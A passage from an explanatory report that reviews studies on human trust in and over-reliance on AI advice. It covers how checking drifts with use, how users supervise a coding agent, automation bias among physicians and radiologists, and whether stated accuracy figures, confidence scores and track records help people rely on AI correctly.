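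The speed of the drift depends on the stakes. If a wrong answer cost £1,000, the threshold would be 0.2%, and the office manager would need 491 answers without a visible fault before she stopped checking. This suggests that users will stop checking sooner when errors do less harm or checking takes more work. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of an AI system for reviewing research literature, provides some support. People who expected the system to save them more time were more willing to accept its output unchecked (ρ = 0.30, p = .017), perhaps because checking would have used up the time they hoped to save.

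*Verification Learning Theory* proposes a similar model, though nobody has yet tested it on real users. A user's first estimate of the AI's reliability is the one she was told to expect, and she revises it after each answer, as in the Beta model. As her estimate rises, she becomes less likely to check. But unlike the office manager, users in this model get a correct explanation after every answer, so every error lowers their estimate.

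### Trust over repeated use

Some ratings rise with use. In the relationship study by Akbulut and colleagues, ratings of the chatbot's competence rose over five days, but nobody could say how good the advice was.

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over about six months. The share using AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. Average ratings of its reliability on an eight-point scale were 4.1, then 5.0, then 4.9, so any increase came between the first two surveys. The surveys had only 21, 36 and 23 respondents, not all of them the same people, and the researchers ran no significance tests. They measured accuracy only on four maths problems, so they couldn't tell whether the AI deserved higher ratings for the respondents' other work.

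In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) had the same 71 computer science students rate GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, before and after a lecture about it, and again after a ten-day project in which they used it. The table shows the students' average agreement with three statements, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Before lecture | After lecture | After project |
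|---|---|---|---|
| They trust Copilot overall | 2.96 | 3.08 | 3.15 |
| They believe its output even when unsure that it is correct | 2.42 | 2.49 | 2.55 |
| Its output is as good as a highly competent person's | 2.73 | 2.86 | 3.14 |

Of these changes, only the rise in the last row after the project was statistically significant. Agreement with the second statement, which comes closest to describing trust when users cannot see whether answers were correct, hardly changed. When Shah and colleagues asked students directly whether their trust had changed during the project, 39% said it had risen and 37% said it had fallen.

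Programmers can see many of an assistant's errors. More than half of the students whose trust fell during the project mentioned incorrect code, and more than half of those whose trust rose mentioned correct code. The study therefore covers users who get a fair amount of feedback on whether the assistant was correct. Trust might rise more among people who use an AI for questions where errors stay hidden, but the study can't show this.

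The same problem affects the best experiment on reliance over successive decisions. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, 87 people in the UK forecast a river's water level ten times. They all got the same advice, labelled as coming from either an algorithm or an expert. The first piece of advice was badly wrong and the other nine were good. Between the second forecast and the tenth, the change in the weight participants gave the advice was 0.28 higher for the algorithm than for the expert (p < .10). After the researchers allowed for participants' initial expectations, the difference was 0.32 (p < .05).

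Participants saw the true water level after every forecast, so they could learn that the later advice was good, and it was reasonable to give it more weight. Drift would require reliance to rise without such evidence. Jones and colleagues found no such rise in the five conversations without feedback that they studied.

### Approving an agent's actions

The best records of how supervision changes with experience come from the AI company Anthropic's analysis of how people used Claude Code, its agent that writes and runs code. By default, Claude Code asks users to approve each action, but users can let it proceed without asking. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and this share rose with experience. *Measuring agent autonomy*, jc-aiwiki's summary of the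 same research, puts the share at over 40% for users with at least 750 sessions.

Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often during complex tasks, so they had not simply stopped supervising it. In jc-aiwiki's summary, the interruption rate rose from 5% among fairly new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Experienced users may have stopped approving each step and instead watched the work, stepping in when something looked wrong. This could be better supervision, but it would catch only the errors that users could see.

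The rise in automatic approval may also have a simpler cause. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, reprinted in The Greek Courier, 2026) notes that manual approval is the default. Some users may have wanted more automation from the start and taken a while to change the settings.

People who approve actions one by one may not be examining them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission to take an action. Most of these actions were probably safe, so a careful user would have approved nearly all of them too. Users were more critical of Claude's plans and rejected 39% of them.

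Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to find out whether people were examining the requests, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. The researchers knew the command was wrong, so approving it was clearly over-reliance.

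The decline fits the idea that a long run of harmless requests makes people less careful. But it happened within a single session, so the testers may have been tired or bored rather than more trusting. They also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would not damage their own projects. Anthropic published these results while introducing an automated reviewer to replace manual approval, so an independent replication would be valuable.

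### What people report about checking

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked 319 people who used AI at work at least weekly to describe tasks they had done with it. Participants said they had thought critically in 555 of 936 examples, or 59%, but this included setting goals and improving prompts as well as checking answers. Of the 319 participants, 114 mentioned comparing the AI's output with outside sources or their own knowledge, and 23 mentioned checking sources that the AI had cited.

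Lee and colleagues found that participants were less likely to report critical thinking when they were more confident that the AI could do the task. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale roughly halved the odds, which would lower a 60% chance of critical thinking to about 43%. General trust in AI had no detectable effect after the researchers accounted for confidence in the particular task.

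Some of the explanations resemble the office manager's reasoning. Of the 319 participants, 83 said they didn't reflect because they trusted or relied on the AI, and some of them cited good past experiences with similar tasks. Others said the task was trivial (55 people), they had no time (44), or they couldn't inspect the answer properly (58). But Lee and colleagues questioned each person only once and did not measure the AI's accuracy, so their results can't show that anyone's confidence had risen, or that those who thought less critically were wrong to do so.

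*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) found no clear link between trust and checking. In a survey of 153 people, most of whom used chatbots daily, the correlation between general trust in a chatbot's answers and double-checking them was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). After Pyae excluded five people who had given the same response to every item, the correlation was −0.12 (−0.28 to 0.04), so trusting users may still have a weak tendency to check less. The survey measured trust and checking with one question each, which makes a real link harder to detect.

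Estimates of how many people check AI answers vary widely. In Pyae's survey, 67% said they double-checked information before acting on it. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* cites a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking it. The samples and questions differed, and someone who checks important answers but not trivial ones could truthfully say yes to both. Since each survey questioned people only once, neither can show whether checking declines over time.

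### Other reasons for checking less

Experienced users may differ from new ones because the cautious users have left. Suppose 100 people start using an agent. Eighty always approve its actions by hand and 20 always approve them automatically, so 20% of sessions use automatic approval. If 50 of the cautious users quit and everyone else stays, the share rises to 20 out of 50, or 40%, even though nobody has changed their habits. The comparison of new and experienced Claude Code users can't rule this out unless it follows the same people. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) found that students who used ChatGPT more often trusted it more, but this could also be selection, since they may have used it more because they already trusted it.

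People also learn which tasks to give an AI. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) reports interviews with long-term users, 22 of whom had stopped using a chatbot for some tasks but kept it for others. Suppose a chatbot is wrong on 2% of one kind of task and 20% of another, and a user gives it equal numbers of each. Its overall error rate is 11%. If she stops using it for the second kind, the rate falls to 2%, which is below the office manager's 4% threshold, so she can sensibly check less. The interviews are also evidence against drift, because many participants still assumed an answer was wrong until they checked it.

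Users may get better answers as they learn to write better prompts. About 15% of Shah and colleagues' students said after their project that Copilot's output depended on prompt quality. The models improve too. If the chatbot's error rate fell from 10% to 3%, the office manager would be right not to check the tax answers, but she would have stopped checking for a bad reason and would not notice if the rate rose again.

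Claude Code's longest stretches of work without a pause grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, according to jc-aiwiki, while the median stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase was steady, without jumps when Anthropic released new models. The Decoder reports that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product may all have contributed.

It is therefore plausible that trust rises with long use, but these studies don't establish it. Trust ratings rose in some studies, usually by small amounts. Experienced users of one coding agent approved fewer of its actions individually but interrupted it more often. The claim that long use leads to over-reliance has the least support, because no study followed users over months while also measuring how often they checked the AI's work and how accurate it was on their tasks.

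People can also over-rely on an AI without any drift. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants often accepted a chatbot's answer in their first conversation with it. If the office manager had expected from the start that only 3% of answers would be wrong, she would never have checked the tax answers, so long use could not have reduced her checking.

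## How far can knowledge of the subject replace outcome feedback?

The office manager stopped checking tax answers because each check cost her £2 and she thought errors were rare. An accountant might check the same answer in seconds because she knows the rule or where to find it. If a check costs her 20p and an error would still cost £50, she should keep checking unless she thinks fewer than 0.4% of the answers are wrong, compared with 4% for the office manager.

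Knowledge also makes the accountant's own first answers more accurate, so she learns more from whether the chatbot agrees with them. She can reject some answers immediately, such as one that puts the standard rate of VAT in Britain at 35%. She also knows where mistakes are likely, for example in rules that changed last April. The chatbot that got 1% of 800 easy questions and 40% of 200 hard ones wrong made 88 errors. Someone who could tell which questions were hard would find 80 of those errors by checking 200 answers, while someone who checked 200 at random would find about 18.

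But the accountant still doesn't get outcome feedback. When she and the chatbot disagree, she may misjudge which of them is wrong. The experiments below, most of them with doctors, show how often experts judge this correctly.

### Producing an answer and verifying one

People can sometimes verify an answer that they couldn't have produced. Few could quickly find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 and 97 do. Other answers are as hard to verify as to produce. If a chatbot reports that a 60-page lease contains no unusual clauses, a solicitor has to read the lease to be sure.

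If an AI marks a suspicious spot on a scan, a radiologist can look at that spot, but if it marks nothing, she has to search the whole image. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans, some of which an AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

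AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study of the opposite error, in which the AI missed cancers. The median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39%, and readers spent less time on the cases the AI had missed. Experts may find it harder to catch an AI's omissions than its false alarms, but the two studies differed in too many ways to establish this.

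Someone who checks an AI's answer correctly may also fail to act on what she finds. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists saw wrong estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19% of the cases they had classified correctly, they still changed the patient's care to follow the wrong estimate.

### Wrong advice on X-rays and mammograms

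Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious mammograms looked on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the system credible, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often see chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight cases, six with right advice and two with wrong advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI. The chest X-ray figures in the table are calculated from the reported shares of participants who resisted both, one or neither piece of wrong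 advice, and the gap between right and wrong advice.

| Group | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms: inexperienced radiologists | 80% | 20% |
| Mammograms: moderately experienced radiologists | 81% | 25% |
| Mammograms: very experienced radiologists | 82% | 46% |
| Chest X-rays: radiologists | about 90% | about 50% |
| Chest X-rays: other physicians | about 75% | about 38% |

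With mammograms, experience made a large difference when the AI's suggestion was wrong but almost none when it was right, so the value of experience depends on how often the AI is wrong. If 30% of suggestions were wrong, very experienced readers would get about 71% of mammograms right and inexperienced readers 62%. If 5% were wrong and readers reacted to them in the same way, very experienced readers would get 80% right and inexperienced readers 77%.

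Neither experiment had a group without advice, so we can't tell how well these doctors would have done alone. In the X-ray experiment, though, wrong advice was assigned to cases at random, so differences in case difficulty can't explain the gap.

Radiologists were better than the other physicians at recognising bad advice. They rated wrong advice about 1 point lower than right advice, while the other physicians rated it 0.4 points lower. Radiologists also rated advice lower if they thought it came from an AI, but this did not make their diagnoses significantly more or less accurate, so their stated trust was a poor guide to how much they relied on the advice. Individual radiologists also varied a lot, with about 28% resisting both pieces of wrong advice and another 28% getting both cases wrong.

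Wrong advice was especially harmful in two cases where the problem lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where doctors often miss things. A radiologist who knows about these blind spots can check them again whatever the AI suggests.

### Physicians using language models

A more recent paper, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), also measured how well physicians did alone. In its experiment, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions on their own. They then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model system that cites passages from guidelines and a textbook, judged whether the passages supported the answer, and answered again. Nobody told them which answers were right. The table is calculated from the reported counts.

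| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physicians correct before seeing it | Physicians correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 73% | 90% |
| Wrong | 92 | 52% | 34% |
| All | 736 | 71% | 83% |

The questions that CORA got wrong were also harder for the physicians. Their final accuracy was 56 points lower on these questions, but 21 points of that gap existed before they saw CORA's answers.

These physicians made more errors by rejecting right advice than by accepting wrong advice. CORA alone was right at first in 171 cases, and the physician alone in 48. Physicians kept their wrong answer in 61 of the 171 cases and gave up their right one in 17 of the 48. They ended with the right answer in 64% of these disagreements, and would have reached 78% by always following CORA. They could not have known this in advance, and in a clinic some of the errors CORA introduced might do more harm than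 the ones it could have prevented.

Other trials suggest that physicians fail to get the full benefit of good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model scored higher on its own. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials in which AI improved physicians' performance, but physicians with AI did not reliably beat the AI alone.

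Physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study were supposed to read the evidence CORA cited, but their reading sometimes misled them. When CORA was wrong, they kept their own correct answers in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no support for its answer in the cited passages, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought a passage supported it. The numbers are small, and physicians who were already inclined to believe CORA may have judged its sources more generously.

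Training in the use of AI doesn't prevent these mistakes either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians offered error-free recommendations scored 85%, and those offered recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73%. If the second group did as well as the first on the three unaltered cases, it would have scored about 62% on the other three. The trial had no comparison group without AI.

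In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Some physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the judgement of three other models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. This information may have led them to use knowledge they already had, or they may have just relied on the ratings.

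The total harm from wrong advice depends on how often the AI gives it. In the trial of pathologists reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations, and 12 observations met a strict definition of harm from adopting its errors.

### How people decide to overrule an AI

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while using an AI. Some predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and others guessed a person's profession from a biography. They had already judged the same 16 cases without the AI. The AI was right about ten of the 16.

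Participants overruled the AI for three main reasons. Some had a strong view of the answer, like the participant who ignored a prediction about a truck driver because truck drivers can earn good money. Others thought the AI had misread a feature of the case. One concluded that the person in a biography was not a professor because the AI had picked up the word "university" but missed "adjunct". Others saw a sign that the AI was unreliable, such as earlier mistakes about similar people. Someone who knows little about the subject can use only the third reason.

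Each participant saw two kinds of explanation. One showed how much each feature, such as age or a particular word, contributed to the prediction. The other showed two similar past cases, with the AI's predictions and the true answers. The table combines the two tasks.

| Who was right at first | Final accuracy with feature weights | Final accuracy with past cases |
|---|---|---|
| Participant and AI | 94% | 100% |
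| Only the AI | 71% | 62% |
| Only the participant | 42% | 63% |
| Neither | 6% | 25% |

Overall, participants were right 61% of the time on their own, 63% with feature weights and 71% with past cases. When participants had been right and the AI wrong, feature weights often led them to abandon their answer. Some admitted that their own view was weak, and a few followed the AI even though its explanation made no sense to them. Chen and colleagues treat these figures as exploratory because they had so few participants.

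### Experts who believe only one kind of advice

In *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion*, Basu, Dennis and colleagues studied experts who assessed investments with AI advice. The experts judged each investment partly by explicit criteria, which someone could write down as rules, and partly by tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words. They thought the AI could handle the explicit criteria but not the tacit knowledge.

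The AI's advice against investing significantly influenced the experts, because they believed it could have found a sufficient reason in the explicit criteria alone. Its advice to invest had no significant influence and instead prompted them to examine the investment themselves, focusing on the tacit criteria. They did not show this asymmetry with human advice.

The experts' reasoning is sensible up to a point. Suppose an investment succeeds if and only if the accounts are sound and the founders are able, and that each is 50% likely, independently of the other. The AI judges the accounts perfectly but has no information about the founders. The chance of success is 25% before any advice. Advice against investing lowers it to zero, and advice to invest raises it to 50%. An expert who hasn't read the accounts should change her estimate by 25 percentage points in either direction, even though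 she still has to assess the founders after a favourable recommendation. If she has already read the accounts, neither recommendation should change her estimate.

Experts who accept only negative advice will tend to invest too little. They may never discover this, because they often see results only for the investments they make.

### Confidence that exceeds competence

Experts can use their knowledge well only if they know how good it is. Psychologists describe the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who lack a skill also cannot see how badly they are doing. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) studies this using logical reasoning problems and AI advice, and argues that people who overestimate their competence may rely on AI less appropriately.

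AI can also raise people's confidence without making that confidence more accurate. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when an AI suggested the right diagnosis and 40% when it suggested a wrong one. They were somewhat more confident with the AI than without it (p = .058), but their confidence did not vary with whether the AI was right.

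Regular use of AI may make people worse at judging their own performance. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes small to moderate declines in the accuracy of people's judgements when they routinely hand work to AI and seldom evaluate themselves. It names lack of feedback as one cause of shallow self-evaluation. The studies it covers use very different tasks and measures, so its overall estimate is only a rough guide. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a paper, *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, on the disconnect between people's performance and their awareness of it.

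A user could make this mistake by counting answers she got with the AI's help as evidence of her own ability. Suppose a physician answers about 71% of two-option questions correctly and an AI about 88%, with independent errors. When they disagree, the AI has a 75% chance of being right. If she thinks her accuracy is 83%, she will put that chance at 60%. If she thinks it is 90%, she will put it at 45% and keep her own answer.

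Knowledge of one field may also not help people judge AI answers in another. The internal and emergency physicians in Gaube and colleagues' experiment had medical degrees and regularly saw chest X-rays, but wrong advice misled them more often than it misled radiologists. This is only indirect evidence, because nobody tested the same people in two fields. A solicitor who knows how often a chatbot is wrong about employment law can't assume the same error rate when she asks it about her knee, and she will be much less likely to notice its errors there.

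### What expertise can detect and what only outcomes can

An expert can notice when an AI's answer conflicts with what she knows, but she can't tell from the conflict alone whether she or the AI is wrong. If the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had judged CORA by their own final answers, they would have counted 67 of its right answers as wrong and up to 61 of its wrong answers as right. These mistakes could have nearly cancelled out, giving an estimate of about 87% for CORA's accuracy, close to the true 87.5%, but the physicians would still have been mistaken about which answers to reject.

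When an expert and the AI share an error, she may see no conflict between its answer and what she believes. In 44 decisions, CORA and the physician were both wrong at first, and by the reported counts none of those physicians went on to find the right answer. Whole professions can share an error. In 1975, a stomach specialist would probably have approved an AI's claim that stress and excess acid were the main causes of ulcers, because it matched her textbooks. Doctors changed their minds after researchers identified a bacterium that causes many ulcers and found that patients who took antibiotics for it were much less likely to relapse.

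Outcomes from similar cases can reveal some of these shared errors. In Chen and colleagues' study, participants who had been wrong along with the AI reached the right answer in 10 of 40 decisions when they saw how two past cases had turned out, compared with 3 of 47 when they saw feature weights. The five participants who had done worst alone, with 44% of their answers correct, reached 70% with past cases and 52.5% with feature weights. Their low scores were probably partly bad luck, so some improvement was likely anyway, but that doesn't explain why they improved more with past cases than with feature weights.

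## Can published accuracy figures and track records replace experience?

Chen and colleagues' participants benefited from seeing how two past cases had turned out. A published accuracy figure summarizes many such cases. If a company tests its AI on 1,000 questions and reports that it got 90% right, a user who has never seen an outcome can draw on the results of that test. This figure is called stated accuracy because users are told it and haven't observed it themselves. Lu and Yin's participants relied on a model more when its stated accuracy was higher, but they never saw whether the figure matched the model's performance.

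### Before and after seeing results

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) compared the effects of stated accuracy figures and experience with a model. In the first experiment, 1,994 online workers predicted the outcomes of 40 speed dates. After each answer, they saw a model's prediction and could change their own. Some got no accuracy figure. Others read that the model had been correct for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the daters in a large data set, and saw the figure again with every prediction. Every group saw the same predictions. After 20 dates, everyone saw their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was 80%.

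Before they saw that screen, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate generally followed it more than the others did. Those who had read 60% or 70% followed it about as often as those who had read no figure. Even the high figures had a modest effect. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023), participants' final answers agreed with the model's about 75% of the time when they saw no figure and about 80% of the time when they saw a figure of 90% or 95%. A bonus of ten cents for each right answer made no detectable difference.

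The stated figure accounted for about 6% of the variation in people's switch fractions before the screen and 1.4% after it, so the differences between the groups shrank by roughly half relative to the spread between individuals.

An ideal learner might have changed her mind much less. The researchers had tested their models on 500 daters, so a user who took the 95% figure at face value would start with a Beta(475, 25) prior, equivalent to having seen 475 right predictions and 25 wrong ones. Seeing 16 more right and four more wrong would lower her estimate only to 94%. A user who had read 60% would move to 61%. For the gap between the groups' estimates to halve, users would have to give the whole test only as much weight as about 20 results. This comparison is rough, because reliance doesn't rise in proportion to belief, and participants knew only that the data set was "large". Users may also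 reasonably discount a test that someone else ran on other people. But 20 results are a small sample, and Yin and colleagues warn that a few early errors could make people distrust an accurate model.

Participants in every group agreed with the model more often after seeing the results screen, including those who had read that its accuracy was 95% and then saw it score 80%. An exploratory analysis suggests that they were comparing the model's results with their own. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done at least as well as the model, so the screen gave nearly everyone a reason to rely on it more. But every group saw the screen, so some of the increase may have come from practice or fatigue.

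In a second experiment, with 757 people, the model's stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and the screen showed a record of 55% or 100%. Stated accuracy affected reliance after a perfect record but had no detectable effect after a poor one. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, used stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, and these affected reliance even after a poor record, perhaps because they were further apart. The model's record in the first half strongly affected how often people switched in the second half, although the second-half predictions were identical for everyone.

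These experiments measured how often people followed the model. They don't show whether a higher accuracy figure made people better at following the model when it was right and overruling it when it was wrong.

### A figure that people understood

In a study by He and colleagues, 281 people approved or rejected ten loan applications, first alone and then with a system's advice. One group saw only the advice. A second also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third read the same figure with an analogy, for example that the system was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, the punctuality of French trains or the AstraZeneca vaccine against covid. The system gave correct advice on seven of the ten applications.

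Neither the accuracy figure nor the analogies had a significant effect on how often people switched to the system's answer, accepted its corrections, or kept their own right answers when it was wrong. Final accuracy was 54% with advice alone, 55% with the figure and 48% with an analogy, and the drop in the last group was significant. People who knew the subject of their analogy well reported understanding the system better, but they did not rely on it more appropriately.

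The lack of an effect fits the earlier speed-dating results, where accuracy figures of 60% and 70% also made no difference. Yet the 75% figure should have been useful here, because 20 people working without advice in a pilot study got only 43% of the applications right. Someone who knew both numbers would have followed the system every time and got 70% right. The researchers think participants overestimated their own ability. An accuracy figure helps users decide whether to rely on an AI only if they also have a realistic idea of how well they would do without it.

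Participants also agreed with the system more often when it was wrong. The reported errors imply that they ended up agreeing with it on about 80% of the applications it got wrong and 66% of those it got right. The 75% figure could not have helped them tell right advice from wrong, because it was the same for every application.

The researchers suspected that some people distrusted weather forecasts or vaccines and carried that distrust over to the system. In a follow-up, 248 people worked with all three analogies in turn. They knew far more about weather forecasts than about French trains, but their reliance on the system did not differ significantly between analogies. The follow-up had no group without an analogy, so it can't confirm that analogies make decisions worse.

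### What an average leaves out

Suppose an AI gets 98% of easy questions right and 58% of hard ones, and that a fifth of the questions in a test are hard. Its average is:

0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%

A company can honestly report that its AI answered 90% of test questions correctly, but a user's own questions may be harder than those on the test, because people have little reason to ask easy questions when they already know the answers.

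| Share of her questions that are hard | AI's accuracy on her questions |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 80% | 66% |
| All | 58% |

Suppose a user asks only hard questions with two possible answers, and would get 65% of them right on her own. If she believes the 90% figure and assumes that her errors and the AI's are independent, she will think the AI has an 83% chance of being right whenever it contradicts her. The real chance is 43%. If she switches to the AI's answer every time they disagree, her accuracy falls from 65% to 58%.

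She might also choose the wrong AI. A competitor that answers 90% of the easy questions and 80% of the hard ones correctly averages 88%, so it looks slightly worse, but it is 22 percentage points better on her questions.

Publishing separate figures for easy and hard questions would solve both of these problems if she could tell which kind she was asking. She still wouldn't know which hard answers to believe, because the same 58% accuracy figure applies to all of them, including the 42 in 100 that are wrong.

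An average accuracy figure also doesn't show which kind of error an AI makes. If 20 of 100 patients have cancer, an AI that labels everyone healthy is 80% accurate but misses every case. Yin and colleagues describe a survey by Kay and colleagues in which people considered four imagined applications and cared more about the share of real cases a system found than about the share of its alarms that were correct. People with that priority can't tell from the accuracy figure whether a system meets it.

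### A separate number for each answer

Many AI systems can attach a confidence score to each answer, such as 0.9 for an estimated 90% chance of being right. The scores are well calibrated if about 90% of the answers scored 0.9 are right, and likewise for other scores. The scores are often poorly calibrated, which limits what even a careful user can learn from them.

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, showed people such scores in the speed-dating task. They varied whether the model was generally more or less confident, its stated accuracy, and its observed accuracy over the first 20 of 40 dates. After each final answer, participants estimated the probability that the model was right. They gave higher estimates when the model was more confident, but its confidence did not reliably affect how much they said they trusted it or how willing they were to follow it. Stated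 and observed accuracy affected all of these measures. Once participants had seen how accurate the model was, observed accuracy had the largest effect on their trust and willingness to follow it.

This mainly compares people who had a confident model with people who had a less confident one. A person might still use confidence scores to decide which of one model's answers to rely on. He and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people switched more often to predictions with high scores. In another experiment they describe, by Green and Chen, adding confidence scores did not make people's decisions more accurate.

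Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compared several ways of conveying an AI's performance. They asked 272 people, in five groups of about 50, to predict whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000. One group worked alone and another saw only the AI's predictions. A third also learned that the AI was 80% accurate, and a fourth saw a confidence score with each prediction. The fifth saw the 80% figure and the AI's accuracy for similar people, which the researchers calculated by training a second, simpler model to recognise the kinds of people whose income the AI tended to predict wrongly.

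All three kinds of performance information improved participants' decisions. Confidence scores and the figures for similar people also made participants better at telling when to follow the AI, and the figures for similar people seemed slightly more useful. This is the best evidence among these studies that a display can help people rely on AI correctly.

But the researchers had chosen the cases. The AI was wrong about eight of the 40 people. For four of those eight, the confidence score or the figure for similar people was below 80%, and for the other four it was misleadingly high. A participant who overruled the AI only when the number was low could therefore have caught at most four errors, for an accuracy of 90%. Outside an experiment, low numbers might accompany a larger or smaller share of errors. Participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right, so they could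 find out how informative the numbers were. Someone who sees a chatbot's confidence score but never learns whether its answers were correct can't do this.

Even accurate confidence figures may not improve decisions much. Suppose a user answers 90% of easy questions and 65% of hard ones correctly, and the AI from the earlier example labels its answers to easy questions as 98% likely to be right and its answers to hard ones as 58%. She should follow the AI on easy questions and keep her own answers to hard ones. On the test's mix of questions, she would then get 91% right, compared with 90% if she always followed the AI. The labels would matter more if most of her questions were hard.

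### Earnings side by side

When luck affects results, a running total can be more informative than any single outcome. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues asked people to decide how many loaves a bread shop should order each day without knowing demand. Even the best order could look like a mistake by evening, because customers might want twice as many loaves or half as many.

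The analysis included 609 people. In each of 30 rounds, those with AI support chose how many loaves to order, saw the AI's recommendation and could then adopt it. One group also saw the AI's cumulative profit next to their own. Daily demand varied between 450 and 550 loaves for half of the participants and between 50 and 950 for the other half.

| Demand | What participants saw | Rounds in which they followed the AI | Trust at the end (1 to 7) |
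|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Recommendation only | 40% | 4.7 |
| Steady | Recommendation and both profits | 41% | 5.2 |
| Variable | Recommendation only | 50% | 3.5 |
| Variable | Recommendation and both profits | 55% | 4.5 |

Participants who saw the profits trusted the AI significantly more, but they did not follow it significantly more often (p = .44). Altintas and colleagues conclude that showing both performances can improve usage as well as trust, but their results support this only for trust. In September 2022, four months after recruiting the other groups, they recruited the group that saw the profits, so the groups might have differed in other ways.

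On average, participants would have earned about 10% more by always taking the AI's advice, and only 52 of the 609 earned more than the AI did. So people in the study kept under-relying on the AI even though its better record was on the screen.

When demand varied, people followed the AI more often but rated their trust in it about one point lower. They may have doubted their own orders even more than the AI's.

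Cumulative profit has an advantage over an accuracy percentage because it counts large mistakes more heavily than small ones. But someone has to know the outcomes to calculate it. A shop can count its unsold loaves, whereas nobody records whether a chatbot's advice about a friendship was good.

### Practising on the AI's mistakes

Showing people where an AI fails might teach them which answers to doubt. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tried this in *To Err Is AI!* with 234 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. An AI also judged each review and highlighted the words that most influenced its verdict. The AI was right about 80% of the time, but participants did not know this.

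Participants judged ten reviews, did a debugging exercise on eight more, then judged another ten. In the exercise, they decided whether the AI's verdict was right, corrected its highlights, and learned what they had missed. The AI was wrong about four of the eight reviews, and half the explanations were unhelpful. A control group of 57 people judged the same number of reviews without debugging or feedback.

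The exercise did not improve correct reliance. The table shows results for the groups that did it.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 67% | 63% |
| Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

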